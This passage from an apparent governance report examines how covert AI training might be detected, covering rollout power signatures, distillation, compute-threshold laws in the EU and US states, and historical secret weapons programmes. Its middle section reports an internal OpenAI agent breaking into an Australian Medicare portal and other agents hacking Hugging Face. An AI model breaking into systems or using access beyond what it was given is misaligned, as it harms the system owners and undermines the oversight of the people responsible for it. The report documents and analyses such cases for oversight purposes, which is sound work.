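The power swings may become slower instead of disappearing. When generators and trainer take turns, chips that finish early sit idle until the longest rollout is complete. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that this waiting wasted about half the GPU time in one workload. *SortedRL* reports that one round of generation with a 32-billion-parameter model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. A site's load might therefore fall and rise several times an hour, slowly enough for an ordinary utility meter to record. These papers did not measure power draw, so this is an inference from how the chips work. A system that overlaps generation and training would smooth out much of the pattern.

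A sponsor could use older chips sold before anybody began tracking them, which makes purchase records less complete. Ruan and colleagues' mixed-hardware design can use L40 and A100 chips alongside newer H100s, even though their speeds differ by a factor of two or three. INTELLECT-2 could also use consumer graphics cards. A sponsor relying on older chips would need more of them, and more electricity, to do the same work.

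Using distant sites still has drawbacks. *RollArt* (2025) found that sending weights over slow links lengthens training, although overlapping the two stages can hide much of the delay. A raid or theft at any site would also expose the latest version of the model, as in low-communication pretraining.

Reinforcement learning on practical tasks can leave an additional trace, which is demand for ordinary servers alongside AI chips. A model learning to write software needs a separate computer environment for each attempt, where it can edit files and run programs. Cursor ran these environments on ordinary servers in four regions, using a system that can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines per cluster. A large server order is weak evidence of such training on its own, but it could help an investigator who had already found the AI chips.

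### Rollouts and ordinary service

Chips that generate rollouts for reinforcement learning can be hard to distinguish from chips serving customers because they often run the same software. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one system that handles both customer requests and rollouts. A company can also generate rollouts with spare inference capacity in another data centre. *TensorHub* (2026) tested training on 16 chips at one site with generation on 8 chips at another.

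This kind of training is easier to hide for a company that serves the public. The company has a legitimate reason to run models all day, and it could generate rollouts while customers are asleep. Its metered power use would then dip less at night, but this could equally be due to new customers abroad.

An inspector with access to the machines would have better clues. Gholipour and colleagues list several differences between rollouts and ordinary service. In rollouts, the trainer chooses the tasks and sends them in batches, the same tasks can return in later cycles, and the model changes after each update. The output goes back to the trainer instead of to thousands of users.

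A technique from INTELLECT-2 might help an inspector detect that a model is changing. Because strangers ran the generators, the organisers needed proof that each one had used the correct weights. The generators recorded short codes derived from the model's internal calculations, and a checker recomputed them up to 100 times faster than the original generation. An inspector could use a similar check to confirm that a company was running its declared model, but would need access to the weights and a sample of the output, and both customers and developers would have reason to object to that.

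### Longer reasoning, synthetic data and distillation

A developer can also improve results without updating the weights, by letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models on a test of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP reached with 111,300. That is 14 times as many tokens, although the paper gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25.

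Whether replacing some training with longer reasoning saves computing depends on how many answers the sponsor needs. Suppose that a model trained with the worked example's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, enough for 10,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters. A model trained with a tenth as much would save 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in training but use 14 to 25 times as much per answer. The extra computing per answer would use up the saving after 9 to 17 billion answers, or later if the smaller training run produced a model that needed less computing per token. A popular chatbot could pass that number, but a covert project with no customers might never reach it, so longer reasoning could reduce the project's total computing.

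Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. It usually moves computing from training to generation and can increase the total. If the writing model is the same size as the model being trained, and the developer keeps one token in ten, generation takes about 3.3 times as much arithmetic as training on the kept tokens. The developer can generate the data at scattered sites months in advance, and the models that write it do not need regular updates. Better data might shorten the final training run, but by how much is uncertain.

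Distillation trains one model to reproduce the answers of a stronger one. If the sponsor has to build the stronger model first, distillation adds to its total computing. If somebody else has built it, the sponsor avoids most of the computing, because that took place in another organisation's data centres. The copy tends to perform worse than the original. Jaghouar and colleagues report that a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.9 on a mathematics competition, against 78.6 for DeepSeek-R1 itself.

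A sponsor that distils a closed commercial model must also send it a very large number of questions. *Signals in the Noise* points out that frontier inference runs through a few cloud providers and describes them as a promising place to watch for AI agents outside human control. The same providers could look for customers collecting answers on a large scale, but they would see nothing if the sponsor ran an openly released model on its own chips.

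Repeating amplification and distillation could make a model more capable than its original teacher. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used extra computing to search for good moves, trained its network to predict them without the search, and repeated the process over 29 million games. The final network played at a professional level even without search. Ord says it is unclear whether this would work for language models and that, as of October 2025, no laboratory had visibly succeeded. The process would still use a lot of computing, mostly for inference during training.

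### The dispute over training-compute rules

Ord (2025) warned in the February version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that rapid growth in inference after release could derail rules based on training compute. In the milder October version, he says that this shift could weaken those rules and make frontier models harder to track through the largest data centres, but that governments need not abandon compute thresholds. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi also criticises rules centred on training and proposes reforms.

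Ord's main example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate gives a similar figure, about 16,000 times. They disagree about whether extra reasoning keeps improving performance up to that point. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, gains level off in every period, and models with more training score higher at any given amount of reasoning. Ord accepts that performance often plateaus, but expects developers to keep extending the range over which more reasoning helps.

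Ruiloba Portilla has the better evidence on current models, though he wrote the analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had proposed the limits he was testing. Many of his training-compute figures are estimates, and he did not study systems that generate many answers and select the best. His data also show that the amount of reasoning a model can use before its score levels off has generally grown. He considers synthetic data and repeated distillation a more serious challenge to the limits than longer reasoning alone.

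Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because rules can count its FLOP as training. Ord notes that the European Union's AI Act does so but requires oversight only when a developer puts the model on the EU market. A company could therefore improve a model internally for months without outsiders knowing. The institute's proposal includes a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for training after pretraining. At the worked example's speed, about 29 H100s would reach that limit in 100 days, and that is far too few chips to find from the outside.

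Reinforcement learning at the frontier is much larger. Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much computing for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining, and he puts the amount used after pretraining at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. Half of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole model would be 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the worked example's speed, those amounts would take 29,000 to 72,000 H100s running for 100 days, and could take more because generation does arithmetic more slowly. Ord also thinks that this computing produced little improvement. If he is right, a covert project would need a large number of chips to make much progress by this route.

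There is little evidence from 2026 about how much compute leading developers use after pretraining, since companies rarely disclose even their total training compute. The small *CantoneseLLM v2* project used 1,697 GPU-hours for its main reinforcement learning stage and 327 for its other training stages combined, but it started from models others had pretrained. Its ratio shows that reinforcement learning can account for most of a sponsor's training compute when the sponsor starts from an open model, but it is weak evidence about companies that pretrain their own.

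The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* begins its monitoring of chips by distinguishing inference from training, and a fleet of generators might pass as inference. However, the draft also bans groups of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities, so the 58,000 generators in the example would need 3,625 separate locations to comply. If the sponsor instead put them in monitored data centres, inspectors would have to check whether the model was changing and where its answers went.

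## Domestic regulators and foreign intelligence services compared

Checking whether a model is changing requires access to the machines that run it. A legislature can give its own regulator that access, but a foreign intelligence service has to break in, recruit an insider or rely on what it can observe from a distance.

### What each observer can obtain

The table compares a well-equipped foreign intelligence service with a domestic regulator that has every power a legislature might reasonably grant. Most real regulators have fewer powers.

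| Signature | Domestic regulator | Foreign intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Planning files, building permits, site visits | Satellite images, recruited contractors |
| Electricity | Connection requests, meter readings | Images of substations, stolen grid data |
| Heat and cooling | Equipment lists, air and water permits | Counts of cooling fans, thermal images |
| Chips | Invoices, customs declarations, asset registers | Records of sellers in its own country, intercepted orders |
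| Money | Tax returns, audited accounts, bank reports | Intercepted payments |
| Staff | Interviews, with penalties for lying | Recruited insiders, job advertisements |
| Training runs | Scheduling records, training logs | Intrusion into the operator's network |
| Capability | Test results, direct access to the model | Stolen test results or weights |
| Incidents | Compulsory reports, internal logs | Intercepted messages, traces on its own country's computers |

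A domestic regulator can demand records from several sources and compare them. If a company tells the planning office that it is building a warehouse but asks the utility for 245 MW, an official who has both files will notice the contradiction. Banks can be a third source. Wasil and colleagues describe an international bribery scheme in the early 2010s that was exposed by one bank's report of suspicious activity, which led to the seizure of more than $100 million. A foreign intelligence service might steal one of these files, but it can't demand the others, and it has to consider whether the stolen file was planted.

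A foreign intelligence service can search more widely than a domestic regulator, which has to know whom to ask. An intelligence service also doesn't need legal grounds for suspicion, and it can watch a government as easily as a company.

The two kinds of observation work well together. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check states' declarations and to plan its inspections of nuclear sites. Wasil and colleagues suggest that states could promise not to interfere with one another's satellites, as the United States and Russia did in the START treaties on nuclear weapons.

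### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to declare a large training run. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the amount in the worked example, is among the most advanced. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or of expecting to reach it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the duty can begin while the developer is still planning the run, because developers allocate computing for large runs well in advance.

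The notification must include the estimated training compute and how the company calculated it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission should therefore know the size of some runs whose developers keep the figure from the public.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says a company risks a fine if it ignores the demand or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. If the documents are not enough, or if the act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, the Commission's AI Office can test the model itself. It can appoint outside experts and ask for the source code. Draft procedural rules described in MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* would also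 let it inspect the weights and the computers that host the model. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the duties.

These powers apply to "providers". The definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91* covers an organisation that develops a model and places it on the market, or puts an AI system into service under its own name. A company that trains a model only for its own researchers therefore appears to fall outside the duty to notify, which matches Ord's reading of the act. The early warning works for developers that intend to sell in Europe, which a covert project would not intend to do.

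### What the American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force.

| Law | In force | What a developer must reveal | Is a purely internal model covered? |
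|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement since August 2026 | Training compute, within two weeks of reaching or expecting to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Apparently not, if it never reaches the EU market |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework; a report at each release; critical incidents within 15 days | Partly: large developers send risk summaries, normally every three months |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours; also a statement of ownership | Partly, as in California |
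| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Partly, as in California |

The dates for the Illinois framework and audits come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three acts.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers some of what AI companies do internally. It applies once a developer starts training a large enough model, even if the developer never releases it. Large developers must publish how they manage the risks of using their models internally, and they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

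The act does not require a developer to state how much computing it used, how many chips it has or where they are. The report due at release includes the release date, the languages the model handles and its intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as a release. An official could read every California filing and still not know which data centre trained a model.

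The revenue test leaves a wider gap. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors, sell nothing, and train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP without releasing it. It would not count as a large developer, so it would not have to provide a framework or internal-use summaries, and it would not have to provide a release report because the model was never released. It would still have to report a critical incident, but California might otherwise never hear of the model from the company.

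New York's version, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adds a statement of ownership. A large developer must give the state its business names, its New York addresses and the names of its principal owners, and renew the statement at least every two years. For a private company, principal owners include everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more. The statement would help an investigator trace a shell company, but only after the company had identified itself as a large developer. New York's new AI office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could require developers to report their training compute without a new law.

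Auditors may be the outsiders best placed to discover concealed training under any of these laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives them access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. An auditor checking how a company manages internal risks might find a model that the company has not disclosed to anyone. But the audit is meant to test compliance with the act's safety framework, not to look for undisclosed training. The company also chooses the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other.

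### US federal and Chinese duties

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 50,000 H100e, also had to report its location and total capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no similar general federal reporting duty appears to have replaced it. Under the three state acts, a developer could meet some or all of its state duties by following a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent.

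China's main published rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public. Some providers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The rules exempt organisations that develop such systems without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover internal models, whatever their size. But the Chinese government can question a company without relying on published rules, so the rules are a poor guide to what it knows.

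### What a company has reason to hide

None of these laws prohibits companies from training large models. An American developer therefore gains little by hiding a data centre from its own government, and the attempt would be expensive. The developer has stronger reasons to keep quiet about what happens inside the data centre. Rivals would like to know what a new model can do and how much computing went into it, and customers and investors might leave if they learned that the model had done something dangerous.

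An incident can remain unknown for a long time even when everybody knows the company and its buildings, as a case in Australia shows. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and text messages released in parliament.

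| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
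| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency, then found that the Medicare server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

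Eighty-three days passed between the breach and the email, nearly as long as the 100-day training run in the worked example. A company with a duty to report can disclose only what it knows, and OpenAI itself may not have known about the breach for up to the first 54 of those days. It found the incident only by reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) links that review to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had hacked the technology firm Hugging Face.

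OpenAI chose to wait the remaining 29 days. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and he apologised for the delay. The disclosure was slow, but there is no evidence that OpenAI meant to hide the breach permanently. Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

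The evidence was on a government server, which is better access than most intelligence services could hope for, but Australia was dealing with a foreign company. Australia's signals intelligence agency had to arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear before the inquiry and sent Kwon instead.

The three American state laws would probably not have forced an earlier report, even if all had been in force. Their definitions of a critical safety incident are nearly identical. Most of the kinds of incident they cover require a death or injury, or a disaster that seriously harms more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of such a disaster. OpenAI describes an agent that looked for answers in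 places where it had no permission to look. Even a reportable incident would have gone first to officials in Sacramento or Albany, who could have decided whether to pass it on.

One publicly known case can't show how many incidents stay hidden, but this one was not isolated. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which its agents had taken unintended actions. Australia is now considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI has said it would welcome such a requirement.

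### Code names and confidentiality agreements

Many American data centres begin under a code name, mostly to keep the project secret from residents, competitors and landowners. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data* lists the usual methods. A company buys land through an unfamiliar subsidiary, partly because sellers would raise their prices if they knew who the buyer was. It may apply for "light industrial" zoning, since many local codes have no category for data centres, or describe the project as a "technology campus". Local officials sometimes sign agreements not to name the company.

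One example is Project Sail in Coweta County, Georgia, a plan for nine buildings with more than 370,000 square metres of floor space. Residents first knew it as a proposal from Atlas Development, but the developer is now Prologis, a much larger property firm. In Indiana, the code name "Project Louie" appears on environmental permit documents for a campus of six data-centre buildings.

In both cases, public officials had the plans, because a site with a code name still needs permits and a connection request. A confidentiality agreement can stop an official from talking to a newspaper, but it would not normally protect the file from a court order or a regulator with a legal right to see it. Code names are therefore weak evidence that a company could hide a site from its own government.

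Officials can know about a site and still have little control over it. In Ashville, Ohio, a developer applied for a data-centre permit on a Friday. The village council passed an emergency 180-day ban on such permits the following Monday, but the developer received the permit two days later. The dispute is now in court.

The state's information is also scattered across offices. A county may know a subsidiary's name but not its parent company, while the utility knows the load but not the tenant. Neither has a reason to ask about training. Unless some agency can collect the files, the government may be unable to identify a training site even when its offices together hold enough information to do so. The Medicare case had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Services Australia initially rated the breach as "low" impact, and nine days passed before Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about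 it, after a minister's adviser had asked by text message whether anyone had told the institute.

A foreign analyst searching public files starts with the same access as a local resident. 404 Media points out that access to construction records varies between states and localities, and a subsidiary's name may not reveal its parent company. Ordinary commercial secrecy can therefore help hide a covert project from foreigners, even where local officials have the complete plans.

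### Limits on a regulator

A regulator with strong powers on paper may not have the staff to use them. In California and Illinois, AI reports go to an office that handles emergencies. New York has chosen its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. These agencies would have to compete with the companies they oversee to hire or borrow people who can read a training log. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its new AI office. Illinois leaves much of the technical work to auditors, and the EU can call on its panel of scientists.

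The volume of records is another obstacle. For its review of past incidents, OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 GPUs, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Sending a regulator a copy of that data over a 10 Gbit/s connection would take about 15 months. In practice, the regulator's staff would have to work on the company's premises, use its computers and start with the records it thought relevant.

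That is one reason why all four laws rely on self-reporting. The developer calculates its own training compute, assesses its own risks and decides whether an incident meets the definition. California's legislature seems to have recognised the difficulty. It told the state's Department of Technology to consider, when reviewing the law's definitions, whether outsiders could check which developers are covered. The first review is due by January 2027.

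Penalties give companies some reason to be honest, but the American ones are small beside the cost of a frontier run. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, about 0.14 per cent of the $0.7 billion chip rental in the worked example. New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for repeated violations. The EU's limit, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, would matter much more to a large company. Bad publicity might matter more still, and legally protected employees can report a false statement. These risks would probably not deter a sponsor that had already decided to break a treaty.

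Computing abroad weakens a regulator's position further. The regulator can order a domestic company to hand over records about its foreign sites, and staff who lie can face penalties, but inspectors can't enter a building in another country without that country's permission. The state acts also have less reach over secret models than public ones. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they affect any developer whose models are available to users in the three states, which includes nearly every major developer in the world, but a secret model has no such users. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it wouldn't cover a model that a foreign subsidiary trained and used entirely abroad.

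Export controls can extend a government's reach to some of those sites. Under the Blue Lantern programme, American officials check the buyers of certain exported weapons before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI chips. It would depend on the host country cooperating and on inspectors being shown what is really there, which prosecutors say did not happen in the Super Micro case. Foreign governments could extend the checks to rented chips by requiring their cloud companies to verify customers' identities. A friendly host government could also inspect a site itself and share the findings. If the host were unfriendly, the regulator would know little more than a foreign intelligence service, and might have to ask its own country's intelligence service for help.

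A domestic regulator is weakest when its own government sponsors the project. New York and Illinois define the "persons" subject to their acts as individuals and nongovernmental organisations, so neither act would cover a federal agency that trained its own model. A private contractor would still be covered in principle. However, California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, and a contract for classified work could well forbid the disclosures it requires. None of the three acts counts lawful federal activity as a source of catastrophic risk. Local offices might still have the building plans and the utility might still have meter readings, but national-security law could prevent both from discussing them. Another country's intelligence service would not be bound by those rules and might learn more about the project than the domestic regulator.

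## State-run secret projects and the historical record

A government that sponsors a covert project can protect it with the same legal powers that it normally uses to expose companies. It can also do things no company can, such as clear civilians from a valley or jail an engineer for talking.

### What a state can suppress

| Power | Evidence it weakens | What a rival can still look for |
|---|---|---|
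| Classify the budget | Public accounts, audits | Payments to foreign sellers |
| Order suppliers to keep quiet | Permits, invoices, connection requests | Chips that left a factory and reached no known customer |
| Build on military land | Planning files, neighbours' complaints | Construction, cooling equipment and heat, seen from above |
| Use a captive power station | Utility records | Fuel deliveries, or a fall in the power sent to the grid |
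| Refuse entry to inspectors | Chip counts, training logs, interviews | The refusal itself, if a treaty promised access |
| Punish leakers | Press reports, formal complaints | Defectors and recruited agents |

None of these powers gets rid of the heat. The 245 MW facility in the worked example would give off as much heat on an army base as in a business park, and foreign satellites pass over both. A base still helps with concealment because fences, guards and generators are normal there, so an analyst has less reason to ask about new ones. A steelworks or a dam already has heavy power lines, so a large electrical connection would not look odd there.

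Secrecy orders also have to reach many ordinary offices, some of which keep publishing procurement records. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* describes a review of 3,800 Chinese procurement records for high-end chips and computing. In about 500 cases, military units, including some that simulate nuclear explosions, had tried to obtain Nvidia hardware. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 Chinese companies on Nvidia's list of partners had won bids to supply organisations that the United States had blacklisted for military ties. Some buyers had concealed their names in the official data, but the suppliers' names were still public.

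The average contract was worth about $250,000, enough for six to eight H100s. A winning bid also does not prove that the chips were delivered. Nvidia's spokesman said that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips. A state that wanted that many for a covert project would be unlikely to invite public bids, so the records mostly show how little a secretive state does to hide its routine purchases.

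A state can use its spies for the larger purchases. Buckley and Barnes, in *China’s spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal*, cite officials who say China's Ministry of State Security has a team helping Chinese companies acquire or smuggle chips. Ilie (2026), in *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia*, reports that the commission coordinating the effort does not publish its budgets or plans. Officials still learned enough about the team to describe it to reporters.

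Punishment deters people who have not yet talked, but it can't undo a leak. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper. Israel jailed him for 18 years, but the newspaper still printed his account.

### Six secret programmes

Governments have hidden large weapons programmes before, and most of the evidence on whether a state could hide AI training comes from analogies with those programmes.

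| Programme | Size | How long it stayed hidden | What revealed it, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States | About 130,000 workers at the peak; $2 billion | Three years from the public, hardly at all from Moscow | Scientists acting as Soviet agents informed Moscow |
| Soviet biological weapons | Some 30,000 to 60,000 staff at dozens of sites | About 16 years, from 1973 to 1989 | A defecting laboratory director told Britain |
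| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Thousands of staff | About nine years, to 1991 | A defector, contaminated clothing, satellite images and inspections informed the United States and the UN |
| Natanz, Iran | Underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | About two years | An exile group told the press in August 2002 |
| Fordow, Iran | Halls inside a mountain for about 3,000 centrifuges | Two to three years from the public | Western intelligence services found it, and their leaders announced it in September 2009 |
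| China's missile silo fields | About 300 silos in three fields | From a few months to about 16 months | Researchers in the United States spotted them in commercial satellite images in 2021 |

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept its purpose from most of its workers. *Life* magazine estimated in 1945 that a few dozen people had understood the whole project, and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. Those who knew included spies, among them Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb's design. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, asked about the plutonium works at Hanford in 1943 but dropped the matter at the secretary of war's request. He received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945, more than three years after Moscow began receiving reports about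 the bomb.

Germany and Japan never found the Manhattan Project's main sites, but they had no satellites. One building at Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium, was about 800 metres long, and Hanford's reactors warmed the Columbia River. An analyst with modern satellite images would easily spot both sites, though perhaps without knowing what they made. The project is therefore better evidence about espionage and workers' loyalty than about whether a state can hide large facilities today.

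An AI project on the same economic scale would be far more visible. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* argues that if the United States pooled its private computing and spent a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, it could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, 400 times the size of the worked example. Even spread over a full year, the run would need the equivalent of about 16 million H100s, or roughly 7 GW of IT power at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha campus in 2028. The sponsor could not hide the existence of such a project from a rival with satellites, though it might still hide what it was training.

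The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for years because its traces were small and ambiguous. A plant that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet Union expanded the programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and ran much of it through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat.

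The dispute went on for over a decade. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who examined the evidence, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible but later led the study that traced the victims to a plume of spores from the laboratory. The outbreak had given other governments reason to strongly suspect a specific site, but they had no account from inside the programme until ten years later, in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. American and British teams visited several sites in 1991 without getting an admission, and the Russian government acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

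Iraq's programme is the closest physical parallel to a hidden data centre because one of its methods, separating uranium with large electromagnets, used a great deal of electricity. The technique dated from the Manhattan Project, and most analysts thought it too old-fashioned to look for. David Kay, who led inspections after the Gulf War, reported that the plant at Tarmiya had no security fence of its own because it stood inside a guarded military zone. It also had no visible power supply of the necessary size because its electricity came through buried cables from a 150 MW substation several kilometres away. A data centre with that supply could do the worked example's run in about five and a half months.

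Before the 1991 war, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iraq's declared nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year to check the nuclear material Iraq had declared. Iraq did some of its secret work in other buildings on the same site. American air planners began the war with two nuclear targets on their list, and inspectors later found more than 20 sites linked to the programme. The programme was exposed partly by luck, when laboratory tests found traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of foreign hostages whom Iraq had held at Tuwaitha as human shields. Its exposure also depended on Iraq's defeat, which gave the inspectors powers that no AI treaty is likely to grant.

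China's missile silo fields show that covers over a site can help analysts identify it. The builders put large domes over many of the excavations, either to hide the work or to keep out the weather. Analysts had already seen similar domes at a missile training area. When Decker Eveleth, a researcher in California, searched satellite images of the desert near Yumen, he found many domes of the same shape, a few kilometres apart. Other researchers then found two more fields. More than a hundred domes in a grid could not pass for warehouses or sports halls, as a single dome might have. A state that hid AI chips in many identical buildings would run a similar risk.

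### Finding a site and identifying it

Several of these sites were visible before outsiders knew their purpose. American officials said in 2009 that they had watched the tunnels at Fordow for several years, but that the early construction could have served more than one purpose. They became confident of its purpose only when Iran began to prepare the halls for centrifuges. The exile group identified the site at Natanz, and a few months later analysts in Washington used satellite images to argue that it was an enrichment plant. The Ajman data centre was also visible before outsiders knew its purpose, though it was not part of a secret weapons programme.

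Finding an unknown site requires a wide search, which produces false alarms. Once analysts suspect a particular place, they can photograph it every week, intercept its communications and look for a source who works there. They must still show that the building is used for AI training, and a state can make this very hard by also using it for other real work. An army's computing centre, for example, needs chips and cooling for weather forecasts and weapons simulations, so finding them there would not prove that it trains AI.

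When a state must declare a site also matters. Iran argued that its secret construction at Natanz broke no rule because its agreement with the atomic agency required it to declare the site only six months before nuclear material arrived. An AI treaty that required a declaration only when training began would similarly allow a state to put the building, power and chips in place in secret.

Public claims about particular secret AI sites in China remain suspicions. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump’s new tariff chaos* (2026) relays a report that the US government believed DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had a data centre in Inner Mongolia full of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. The government was unsure how DeepSeek had obtained them. No document or image confirming this appears to be public. Even if true, the claim concerns a company with smuggled chips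 and would not show that the Chinese state runs a secret project of its own.

*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* is more speculative. It suggests that a huge military complex near Beijing might contain a data-centre campus as well as a command centre. The essay concedes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and adds that the Communist Party would try to conceal evidence of any such programme. That is reasonable, but it means the absence of evidence is compatible with the programme existing or not existing. A better test would be to look for cooling equipment and new power lines as the complex fills up.

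### Programmes that nobody found

Like Grimes's three scandals, the six cases leave out every secret that held. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that observers discover secret programmes at a steady rate, with an average wait of τ years. A historian who studies programmes that began T years ago will know only about those that observers have found since then. For these:

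share discovered = 1 − e^(−T/τ)

average time hidden = τ − T / (e^(T/τ) − 1)

If programmes stay secret for an average of 20 years and began 10 years ago, observers will have found 39 per cent of them, after an average of 4.6 years, and about six in ten will still be hidden. A historian who looked only at the known cases would conclude that such secrets last under five years on average.

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament in 1993. Other governments had suspected it for years, but without his disclosure, the outside world might never have learned how many bombs South Africa had built.

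Governments often keep their discoveries to themselves, so dating discovery from the public announcement creates the opposite error and makes programmes look better hidden than they were. The public learned about Fordow in 2009, years after Western intelligence services had noticed it, and American intelligence may well have known about Natanz before the exiles disclosed it. A sponsor can therefore believe that its secret is safe when a rival has known about it for years. During the war, the United States did not know how much Fuchs had given away.

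Nobody knows which error is larger. The record is good evidence that states can keep projects with thousands of staff secret for several years, and that insiders often do more than satellites to expose them, but it is not enough to calculate the probability that a covert AI project would succeed.

### The covert project in AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, an attempt to supply such numbers. It describes a future in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and open their research to each other. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, and a supplement models what China could hide if it cheated.

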